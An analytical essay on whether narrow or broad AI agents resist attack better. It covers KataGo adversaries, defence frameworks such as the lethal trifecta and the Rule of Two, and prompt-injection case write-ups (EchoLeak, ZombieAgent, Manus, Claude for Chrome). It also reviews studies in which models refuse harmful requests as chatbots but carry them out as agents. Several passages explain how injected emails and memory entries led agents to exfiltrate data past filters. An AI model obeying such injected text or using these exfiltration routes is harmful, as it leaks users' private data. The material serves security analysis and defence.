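The first defence was Wu's own. From December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's training games began from cyclic positions he had picked by hand, and the resulting program easily beat the original adversary. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with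 a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
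| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. This attack doesn't involve rings, so training on them could hardly have prevented it. KataGo had trained on a great many rings through the hand-picked positions and the arms race, so its defeats by slightly different ones are more surprising. People can barely tell these variants apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against. The vision transformer had no special training on rings, but its defeat shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks.

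The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, though training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any one fixed attack takes little computing power, but that attackers who can adapt still have the advantage. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could learn from.

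Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this network cut the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. However, those games came from an adversary trained against a different program, and defences had passed that kind of test before. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he called the underlying issue "still unsolved" because there are too many rare combinations to cover with examples.

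These experiments are strong evidence that a system isn't hard to attack just because it does only one job, even if it does that job better than any human. They are weaker evidence about narrow systems in general, because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tseng and colleagues suspect that part of the vulnerability comes from training a program against copies of itself, and spam filters aren't trained that way.

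### Does knowing more help?

The positive case for breadth is that general knowledge, which KataGo lacked, can help a model detect deception. The model behind a mail agent was trained on text about fraud, office routine and how companies handle personal data. The more it knows, the more ways it has to detect that an attacker's story is false.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a trend that fits this. Early attackers could add instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models became smarter, they fell for this less often, and attackers began to borrow from social engineering, the tricks swindlers use on people. In one 2025 attack, an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It included a request for an employee's details among some plausible chores, and claimed that the assistant was authorized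 to submit those details to an outside address.

OpenAI argues that spotting a malicious email is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, and that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss these attacks. A filter that sees only the email can't tell whether last Thursday's meeting took place, but an agent with access to the calendar could check. This advantage of breadth depends on access to more private data, which is also what the attacker wants.

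The restructuring email worked 50% of the time in testing. The user had asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might describe the company's process for new employees, so the attacker's request looked like part of the task. The model's knowledge of how offices work may even have made it more likely to follow the request, since real offices do send such details to compliance systems.

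OpenAI's observation also doesn't show whether newer models resist attacks better because they know more or because they have had more practice. OpenAI attributes the early failures partly to models having had no training in a hostile environment, and developers have since trained models on attacks. A narrow model with plenty of this training might do better than a broad model with none. The trend also compares newer general models only with older ones, not with narrow systems.

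Piet and colleagues' Jatmo experiment compared single-task models with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the single-task models resisted attack far better, despite GPT-3.5-Turbo's wider knowledge. People who think breadth helps can reply that GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and that the test used only injected commands. They would expect a broad model to do better than a narrow one against a fake review, where the only protection is to notice that the review is fake.

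The comparison between KataGo and human players is also suggestive, but people differ from KataGo in many ways besides breadth. They can learn a new concept from a few examples, and nobody has shown that this ability comes from knowing about things other than Go.

### Lost games and leaked mailboxes

Measured by the harm from each successful attack, a mail agent is clearly more vulnerable than KataGo, however often attacks on KataGo succeed. A successful cyclic attack makes KataGo lose a game of Go, while the user of a mail agent that follows an injected command may lose a mailbox full of private email.

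A failure in Go does little harm, but failures in other narrow systems can do much more. Wang and colleagues give automated trading and self-driving cars as examples where a similar failure could be disastrous. A malware filter has only two outputs, yet wrongly labeling one file "harmless" can let an attacker into a company's network. The harm depends on what other people and machines do with the output, so having few possible outputs limits the damage only if each one is safe to get wrong.

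Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, with a superhuman program, few legal moves and a known attack to defend against. Since they failed to achieve it even there, they expect open-ended applications to be harder still. Their results are evidence against relying on narrowness for safety, but they don't suggest that a broader system would have done better.

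The attackers in these experiments also had advantages that a real attacker may lack. They could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the copy they attacked never changed or blocked them. Someone attacking a commercial agent usually has to go through the company's own service, where the company can notice repeated attempts. These differences affect the success rate, so the attackers' 97% success rate against KataGo is a poor comparison for an agent's score against a fixed list of old injections.

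Wang and colleagues can answer part of this objection. The expert who repeated the attack by hand learned it from game records alone and beat a bot that had no connection with his team. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that even the best human players almost never beat. An attacker can therefore practise on a system they can inspect and use the result on one they can't, though this works much less often when a program does it without human help.

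Attackers often have close access to narrow systems too. A malware author can install a commercial virus scanner and test versions of a program until one passes. If the scanner works offline, its maker may never know, whereas the provider of a hosted agent has a chance to see the failed attempts.

KataGo was public from 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. For about three years it faced practically no attacks of this kind, though it would have done very badly against a determined attacker. A narrow system with a clean record may be similarly vulnerable, especially if nobody has yet had a reason to attack it.

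## The case that permissions matter more than breadth

In the earlier comparison of a mail agent with a spam filter, attacks succeeded far less often against the agent, but its expected loss was much larger, mainly because each successful attack did much more damage. People who think permissions matter most consider this typical. They think an agent's risk depends mostly on which private data it can reach, what hostile text it reads, and what it can send or change, and much less on whether it does one kind of task or fifty.

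According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, an injection may do little harm when an agent runs in a tight sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The same injection could expose data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. The model, the hostile text and the success rate could be the same in both cases.

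### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three powers that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. He argues that an attacker needs untrusted content to give the agent a command, private data to steal, and outside communication to collect it.

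This changes the arithmetic of defence. A defender has to protect every channel that an agent reads, but stealing data takes all three powers, so the defender can choose which one to remove. In symbols, roughly,

chance of theft = P(agent obeys hostile text) × P(it can reach private data) × P(it can get the data out)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, even for a model that obeys every command it reads. Willison distrusts products that are advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Removing a power doesn't have that problem, provided that it really is gone.

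Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not run unsupervised, and Meta suggests having a person approve its actions. The rule is meant to last only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

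Property [C] is wider than Willison's third power. The attack that made OpenAI's Atlas agent send a resignation letter stole no data, so the trifecta doesn't cover it, but the agent had all three of Meta's properties. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta deals only with data theft and welcomed the wider property.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The table shows what happens when the assistant has all three properties and when each one is removed.

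| Assistant's powers | Result of the attack | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The attacker gets the private mail | None, until an attack works |
| [A] removed: reads only trusted senders | The hostile email never reaches the model | No help with mail from strangers |
| [B] removed: no private data or sensitive systems | The model may obey but has nothing to steal | No help with the real inbox |
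| [C] removed: sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The model may gather the data but can't deliver it | Slower replies to anyone new |

The third row hardly works as an email assistant, and Meta's example of it is a test environment. The second row is safe only if the trusted senders are safe, because an attacker who breaks into a friend's account can write from a trusted address. Most people would probably choose the last row, but Meta warns that a user may approve a message without reading it. A false summary could still mislead the user, because the rule deals only with the most serious consequences of an injection.

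Willison soon added a section to his post objecting that Meta's diagram of the rule marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". An agent without access to private data could still, for example, post an attacker's spam on a public forum. He was reluctant to add an exception because it would make the rule less simple.

The Rule of Two classifies systems differently than a test based on breadth would. Another of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. Its work is broad and powerful, but it satisfies the rule because filters keep out material by untrusted authors. A bot that only pays emailed invoices breaks the rule because it reads strangers' text, has access to a bank account and moves money. If permissions matter most, the invoice bot is more dangerous than the coding agent.

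### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI reaches a similar position by comparing agents to customer-service staff. A shop lets its staff give refunds, knowing that some customers will lie to them. It trains the staff to spot liars, but also uses software to cap the refunds they can give. OpenAI wants agents designed the same way, so that a successful manipulation does limited harm.

OpenAI combines this with a standard security method called source–sink analysis. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. ChatGPT uses a check called Safe Url for one kind of sink. When it detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the information to the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

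OpenAI uses permissions but still relies on the model to resist attacks. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for the rare cases where an attacker convinces the model. This suggests that the attack success rate still matters a lot in practice. If the model gave in often, users would see so many confirmation requests that they might stop reading them.

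### EchoLeak and ZombieAgent

Removing a power from an agent can be harder than the table suggests. In two attacks on widely used assistants, the agent could still send data out by a route its developers thought they had closed.

The first is EchoLeak, a software flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the attack in *EchoLeak*. It began with an email worded like a normal request to the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. Copilot could read any mail and files that the employee could. When the employee later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the hostile email, it added an image to its answer and put private data in the image's web address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically,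 and the data went with the request.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a reviewer reading its list of tools might well have decided that it lacked the third power. But it could display images, and loading an image could send data out. Microsoft had partly anticipated this with a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and browser rules that blocked images from unapproved sites. The attackers got past the filter by formatting the link differently, and past the browser rules by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

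Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. *EchoLeak*'s subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, but this refers to the product, not to any victims. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

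ZombieAgent followed an earlier attack called ShadowLeak, in which a hostile email got ChatGPT's research agent to copy private mail into a web address and open it. The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so security software on the user's side could miss it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as given.

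Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, got round this by supplying a set of ready-made addresses. ChatGPT could spell out the stolen data through which addresses it opened and in what order, without altering any of them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes delivering the attack through a hostile email or a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. The attack, a demonstration with no known victims, could reach the user's chat history and connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. Babo reported it on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

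Meta's version of the restriction is stricter. Its hypothetical travel assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, which would have excluded Babo's list because it arrived in an email. The same rule would also stop the assistant from opening most of the links that people send its user.

ZombieAgent also exposes a weakness in applying the Rule of Two to one session at a time, because a new session still has property [A] if the agent's memory contains text from a stranger. ChatGPT can store memories about its user and consult them in later chats. Babo used a shared file to add instructions to that memory, and from then on ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to prevent ChatGPT from combining memory with connected services by blocking memory in any chat that had already used one. But ChatGPT could still consult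 its memory first and then use a connected service.

An attacker can also use an agent's memory to do harm without extracting any data. Radware's team showed that an attacker could alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

### Attacks on Manus, Claude and Muse in 2026

Manus is close to an extreme case of both breadth and permissions. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* describes it as a general-purpose agent that runs each task on a separate cloud machine, where it has full administrative control and unrestricted network access. It can connect to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and many other accounts.

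TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a test of the agent Manus by security researchers at Salt Labs. They first emailed Manus a plain hidden command. Manus began to follow it, but a safety mechanism stopped it and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a piece of JavaScript code in an unusual format. Manus apparently tried to decode the code and, in doing so, ran it on the agent's machine before the warning appeared. The code was harmless, the researchers took no data, and the developers have fixed the flaw.

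The Manus case supports both sides. A model that can run code can be attacked through code, whatever its job is, which supports the view that permissions matter more. But Manus has that permission because its makers want it to handle tasks they can't predict, and a mail summariser wouldn't need it.

One of four attacks that researchers published in July 2026 worked without deceiving a model. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages. The extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it never checked that the click was real. Another extension on the same computer could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had let Claude act without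 asking.

This counts against the argument that narrow systems are safer because developers can list their permitted actions. The list had only nine fixed tasks, but they included reading private mail, so an attacker who could start any of them did not need to write an injection.

Approval prompts can fail too. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the security firm NebuSec had used a web page to extract private conversations and stored memories from Muse, Meta's personal agent. No approval prompt appeared. NebuSec could have extended the attack to the credentials Muse stored for the user's other accounts. This was also a laboratory demonstration, confined to one user's cloud machine, and Meta has fixed the weaknesses.

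### The Binance theft

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance caused a loss of about $6.3 billion. An AI tool played a part, but a smaller one than headlines about a hijacked AI might suggest.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes the attack based on Binance's initial report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered installer while trying to set up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September they interviewed a second employee for a fake job and sent a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those machines had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days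 later the attackers used stolen credentials and that permission to run the script that emptied the wallets.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes, and that the thieves were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and is repaying customers. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls.

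It isn't clear that anyone manipulated the AI tool with hostile text. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could mean an injection, but it could equally mean that the attackers, who controlled the employee's computer, used the tool as the employee would have. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, points out that the other steps needed no language model. The steps he lists in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* include reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions.

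Permissions mattered here, because without the right to deploy software the attackers would have needed another route to the wallets. The theft shows how much excessive permissions can cost in any system. But the permission to deploy was on a human engineer's computer, so it would be a mistake to enter $6.3 billion in the expected-loss formula as the loss from one prompt injection.

### What the incidents leave open

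EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the attacks on Manus, Claude for Chrome and Muse were all demonstrations by researchers. The Binance case was a theft, but it may not have involved manipulation. These cases are good evidence that attacks on agents' permissions are possible, but they provide very little evidence of how often criminals succeed. OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT fail, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or successes.

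Published flaws are also a selected sample. Security firms look for them in famous products, partly because the publicity helps sell their services. In its report on ZombieAgent, for example, Radware invites readers to try its own protection for agents. A way past a company's spam filter is less likely to be publicized. The researchers also didn't attack matched narrow systems, so nobody can calculate from these cases how much more often broad agents fail.

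By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. They included general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, more specialised assistants in Slack and GitLab, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that its user supplies. So the problem isn't confined to the broadest agents. But the list can't show that breadth is irrelevant, because it leaves out the products of each kind that researchers tested without success.

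The 17 entries on the list also don't confirm the trifecta, because any theft of private data by means of hostile text requires hostile text, private data and a way to get the data out. The trifecta is nearly true by definition, which makes it useful as a checklist but means it can't be used to determine whether permissions or breadth better predicts harm. That would take an experiment that varied the two separately, for instance by giving a mail summariser and a general assistant the same permissions and attacking both.

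### Granting permissions task by task

Supporters of the breadth argument can accept everything above and reply that the distinction between breadth and permissions makes no practical difference. An agent that may have to book a flight, answer a customer or fix a program needs access to a payment card, a mailbox and a codebase. If agents need many permissions to be useful across many tasks, then broad agents will be the dangerous ones, even if the danger comes from their permissions.

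Users are already granting this access. TechRadar quotes a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. Willison particularly worries that people connect tools from different suppliers that may each look harmless, and end up with all three powers without anyone choosing that combination. Sometimes a single tool has all three, such as a GitHub connector he describes that could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish changes.

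The usual answer is that an agent that can get many permissions doesn't have to hold them all at once. The Frontier Model Forum describes controls that let a user grant access for a single task, or only once. Some agents also have a logged-out mode, in which they browse without the user's credentials. The Forum also suggests revoking each permission as soon as the agent finishes the task that required it.

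Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a month, meets hostile text equally often in each, and needs all three powers for only five of them. If it holds every permission all the time, an attacker can steal data during any of the 100 tasks. If it gets permissions task by task, theft is possible only during those five, so the expected loss from theft falls by 95% even if the model gets no better at resisting attacks. To get the same reduction through resistance alone, developers would have to cut the attacks' success rate to a twentieth of what it was. In practice, the reduction from limiting permissions would be somewhat smaller, because attackers would target the five vulnerable tasks or plant instructions in the agent's memory.

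Permissions can also change during a task. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web with no private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because hostile text from the web is still in the agent's context when it reads the private data, and would become dangerous again if the agent regained its ability to communicate.

This works well for one-off errands but less well for recurring jobs, which the Forum regards as a main benefit of agents. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day needs access every day, and having to ask for it each morning would make it much less useful. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

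Somebody also has to decide what each task needs, and Tsai and Bagdasarian's rule-writer already had trouble with requests that leave the instructions to someone else. A user who asks an agent to "deal with whatever came in overnight" and wants the whole job done without interruptions has to give it all three powers before anyone knows what is in the mail.

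## Is the same model easier to manipulate when it acts as an agent?

A general assistant and a mail summariser have different tasks and permissions and often run on different models, so it is hard to tell which difference makes one easier to attack. Several teams have avoided part of this problem by keeping the model fixed. They take a model that refuses harmful requests as a chatbot, give it a browser or other tools, and see whether it still refuses.

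Most of these experiments test jailbreaking by the user, not prompt injection by a third party. They are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because a model could resist jailbreaks well and still follow injected commands, or the reverse.

### Turning a chatbot into a web agent

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned GPT-4o from a chatbot into a web agent one part at a time. They ran ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email or posting insults on a teenager's Instagram page, three times each in every configuration. They also used a stock jailbreak passage, which told the model to forget its moral limits because it was in a sandbox where its actions affected nobody. Human judges did most of the scoring.

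| Configuration | Refused and stopped | Refused, then acted | Never refused | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 0% | 0% | can't act |
| + goal in the system prompt | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | can't act |
| + step-by-step action | 73.3% | 0% | 26.7% | can't act |
| + event history (the full web agent) | 53.3% | 0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

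The chatbot refused all 30 times. The first change was to copy the user's goal into the system prompt, as OpenHands, the agent software in this experiment, does to keep the model focused on the goal during a long task. With that change, the model refused 28 out of 30 times.

Next, the model got a list of permitted actions, such as clicking and typing, and chose one action at a time. Clear refusals fell to 73.3%, but only to 83.3% when the model had to write out its whole plan in advance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may miss the purpose of the whole task, since a single step, such as signing in to Instagram, looks harmless by itself.

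The last part was the event history, a record of the pages the agent has seen and the actions it has taken. With this history and a working browser, the agent did not refuse in 46.7% of runs and completed the harmful task in 33.3%. The agent used mock-ups of sites like Gmail and Instagram, so nobody received the phishing emails.

The effect of each part depends on which others are present. When Chiang and colleagues gave the chatbot the action list without putting the goal in the system prompt, it still refused every time. The size of each drop in the table therefore depends partly on the order in which they added the parts.

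OpenHands also has a model reword the user's request before the agent starts work. In one example, a request to talk someone into revealing a social security number became a request to visit the mail site and summarise what it offered. Turning the rewording off raised clear refusals from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the rate of completed harms stayed at 33.3%. With rewording on, the agent may therefore have been doing a harmless task in some of the 46.7% of runs without a clear refusal, so the 33.3% is a better measure of danger.

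On real websites, the agent refused and stopped in only three of 30 runs, but it completed just one harmful task, compared with ten on the mock sites. Real pages are more complicated, and the agent often got stuck on logins or couldn't find the right button. Sometimes it refused, ran into an error and then carried on with a different plan. Weak models in AgentDojo also often failed to finish the attacker's task. Most of the harm on real websites was prevented by the agent's lack of ability, so a more capable agent would not have the same protection.

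These results also count against the explanation that the agent complied because it recognized that the mock sites were fake. The jailbreak passage's claim that no one would be affected was true on those sites, and the model's written reasoning sometimes described a page as a mock-up. If that had made the model more willing to help, clear refusals should have been more common on real sites, but they were much rarer.

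### What 30 runs can show

Fourteen failures to refuse in 30 runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.467 × 0.533 / 30) ≈ 0.18

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 29% and 65%. By the same method, the rate of completed harms could be between 16% and 50%. But three runs of one request tell us less than single runs of three different requests. If the three runs of each request had always agreed, there would really have been only ten observations, and the range for failures to refuse would widen to between 16% and 78%. They can't always have agreed, because 14 isn't a multiple of three, so the right margin is somewhere between the two.

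The gap between the chatbot and the agent is still unlikely to be due to chance. Each request was run three times, so the agent's 14 failures must involve at least five of the ten requests, and the chatbot refused those requests every time. If the two systems were equally easy to jailbreak, five differences would all go against the agent only one time in 32.

The experiment gives good evidence that the whole agent was easier to jailbreak than the chatbot, but only weak evidence about which part of the agent was responsible. For example, adding the event history lowered clear refusals by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 24 points, even assuming the runs were independent.

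### Eight models with and without a browser

The ten requests came from a larger test in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, by Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024). They wrote 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a matching browser version. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal a social security number, while the browser version asks the agent to write the email to a named person at a given address. The main comparison used no jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model attempted.

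| Model | Chatbot | Chatbot, after a long web page | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 7% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 1% | 10% |

All eight models did worse as browser agents. To test whether the length of an agent's input alone could explain this, Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of code from a Wikipedia page before each chat request (middle column). Only Gemini became more compliant. They suspect that safety training includes too few examples of agents at work.

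The gap varies widely between models. It was 62 percentage points for GPT-4o but only eight or nine for o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. Chiang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which had the largest gap of the eight models, so their figures are probably near the top of the range for models of that period.

When people rewrote the requests by hand to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the o1-preview agent attempted 63. Rewriting would presumably have reduced the chatbots' refusals too, so these higher figures are weaker evidence of the browser's effect.

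The effect also appears outside browsers, in coding agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a coding agent multiplied the jailbreak success rate by 1.6 on average.

### Later tests with tools

The models in those experiments are now old. In October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues published *Behavior Beyond Text*, a partial replication on five open models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a plain chat version and versions for a model with tools. In the tool versions, the model had five tools for the request's domain, such as one that retrieves patient records. Simple code then checked whether the model had tried to make a forbidden call, for example by asking for protected health data or filling in a fake approval number.

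Each model made unsafe calls on some of the requests it had refused in chat. The share ranged from 10% for Command R7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

That measure counts only changes for the worse, so it leaves out requests that a model went along with in chat but didn't act on when it had tools. The overall rates rose for two models and fell for three. Qwen3-14B failed to refuse 25% of requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools, and Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose from 24% to 29%. The rate fell from 57% to 35% for Mistral 7B, from 37% to 17% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 33% to 11% for Command R7B.

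This comparison isn't quite fair either, because a model can fail to refuse in chat without producing anything dangerous, and it can look safe with tools just because it seldom uses them. Command R7B, for example, called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the new wording. Their results show that a refusal in chat doesn't reliably predict what a model will do with tools, but not that tools make every model more dangerous.

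In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every run included tools, so the study can't compare agents with chatbots. They measured whether a model's words matched its actions within a single run. When its system prompt encouraged it to use tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but also attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

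In most of the test domains, the scoring counted any attempt to open sensitive records as forbidden, so a model failed even if it then declined to pass them on. That standard is strict, but a hospital wouldn't want an assistant to open patient files at a stranger's request, whatever it said afterwards.

The system prompt made a large difference. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden calls in 31% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph reminder to check authorisation and protect personal data raised that to 73%. This 42-point increase is about as large as the gap Chiang and colleagues found between a chatbot and an agent. Two companies can therefore build agents on the same model and get very different results because their system prompts differ.

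Both Gupta et al. and Cartagena and Teixeira gave their models only four or five tools in one field. A hospital assistant with five tools is fairly narrow, so these experiments test the effect of letting a model act at all, not the effect of giving it more kinds of task. If tools make such an assistant less safe, that fits the view that permissions matter more than breadth.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical and safety report published with the model in February 2026, provides direct evidence on a newer model. In a small pilot, an auditing model tried to get Opus 4.6 to misbehave while it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Opus 4.6 entered detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet, and in another case it helped with the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a violent gang. Anthropic found that some kinds of misuse were absent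 or much rarer when the model had only text to work with, and concluded that its standard safety training is probably less effective in graphical settings. The card gives no rates for this pilot, so we can't tell how much easier the model was to misuse.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings

The system card also reports tests of indirect prompt injection, where the user is honest. Two of them used Shade, an adaptive attacking system from the security company Gray Swan. Shade got either one attempt at each goal or 200 attempts, during which it could improve its attack, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt worked. The browser test used Anthropic's own attacker, with ten attempts per scenario. The table covers Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts. "Safeguards" are separate classifiers that look for injections and warn the model.

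| Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| The same, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% after 200 |
| Browser | 0.29% (average of all attempts) | 2.06% of scenarios after 10 |

VentureBeat reported that an attack which always failed in a "constrained coding environment" succeeded in a graphical interface 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. It concluded that the model was most resistant in the narrow setting and least resistant in the broad one. The numbers are correct, but Anthropic's system card doesn't describe the same attack in both settings. Attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed in the graphical test when the model used extended thinking, so Anthropic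 asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker so that the test would still show differences between models. The card mentions no such change to the coding test.

The original attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in the graphical interface too. Without extended thinking, changing the attacker raised the 200-attempt success rate from 7.14% to 85.7%. Both tests used the same model and kind of setting, so the attacker alone can account for a difference about as large as the one VentureBeat attributed to the setting.

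### The 200 attempts

At 17.8% per attempt, the formula for independent attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.178)^200 ≈ 1

to more than 15 decimal places. It even predicts 86% after only ten attempts, which is more than the attacker achieved in 200.

The attacker revised its attacks as it went, which should have made later attempts more successful and pushed the result above the formula's prediction. The result was lower, so the goals must have differed greatly in difficulty. All the 200-attempt percentages for the graphical interface are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that there were 14 goals and the attacker achieved 11. If the other three were practically impossible, first attempts at the 11 succeeded about 23% of the time on average. The 78.6% figure therefore understates the risk to a user whose agent can do one of those 11 things.

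The 78.6% is also imprecise because it comes from only 14 goals. The 95% interval for 11 successes out of 14 is about 52% to 92%. The coding percentages for other models suggest that there were 40 coding goals, and no successes out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The gap between the two results is much too large to be due to chance, but "0%" doesn't mean that the model can't be hijacked through code.

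### What else differed between the settings

Opus 4.6 worked with screenshots in the graphical interface and mostly with text when coding. Training on written attacks might not protect the model from commands it reads in an image, but the card has no test that changes only whether the model sees images or text. Images can't be the whole explanation, because the browser agent also saw some pages as screenshots and attacks on it rarely succeeded.

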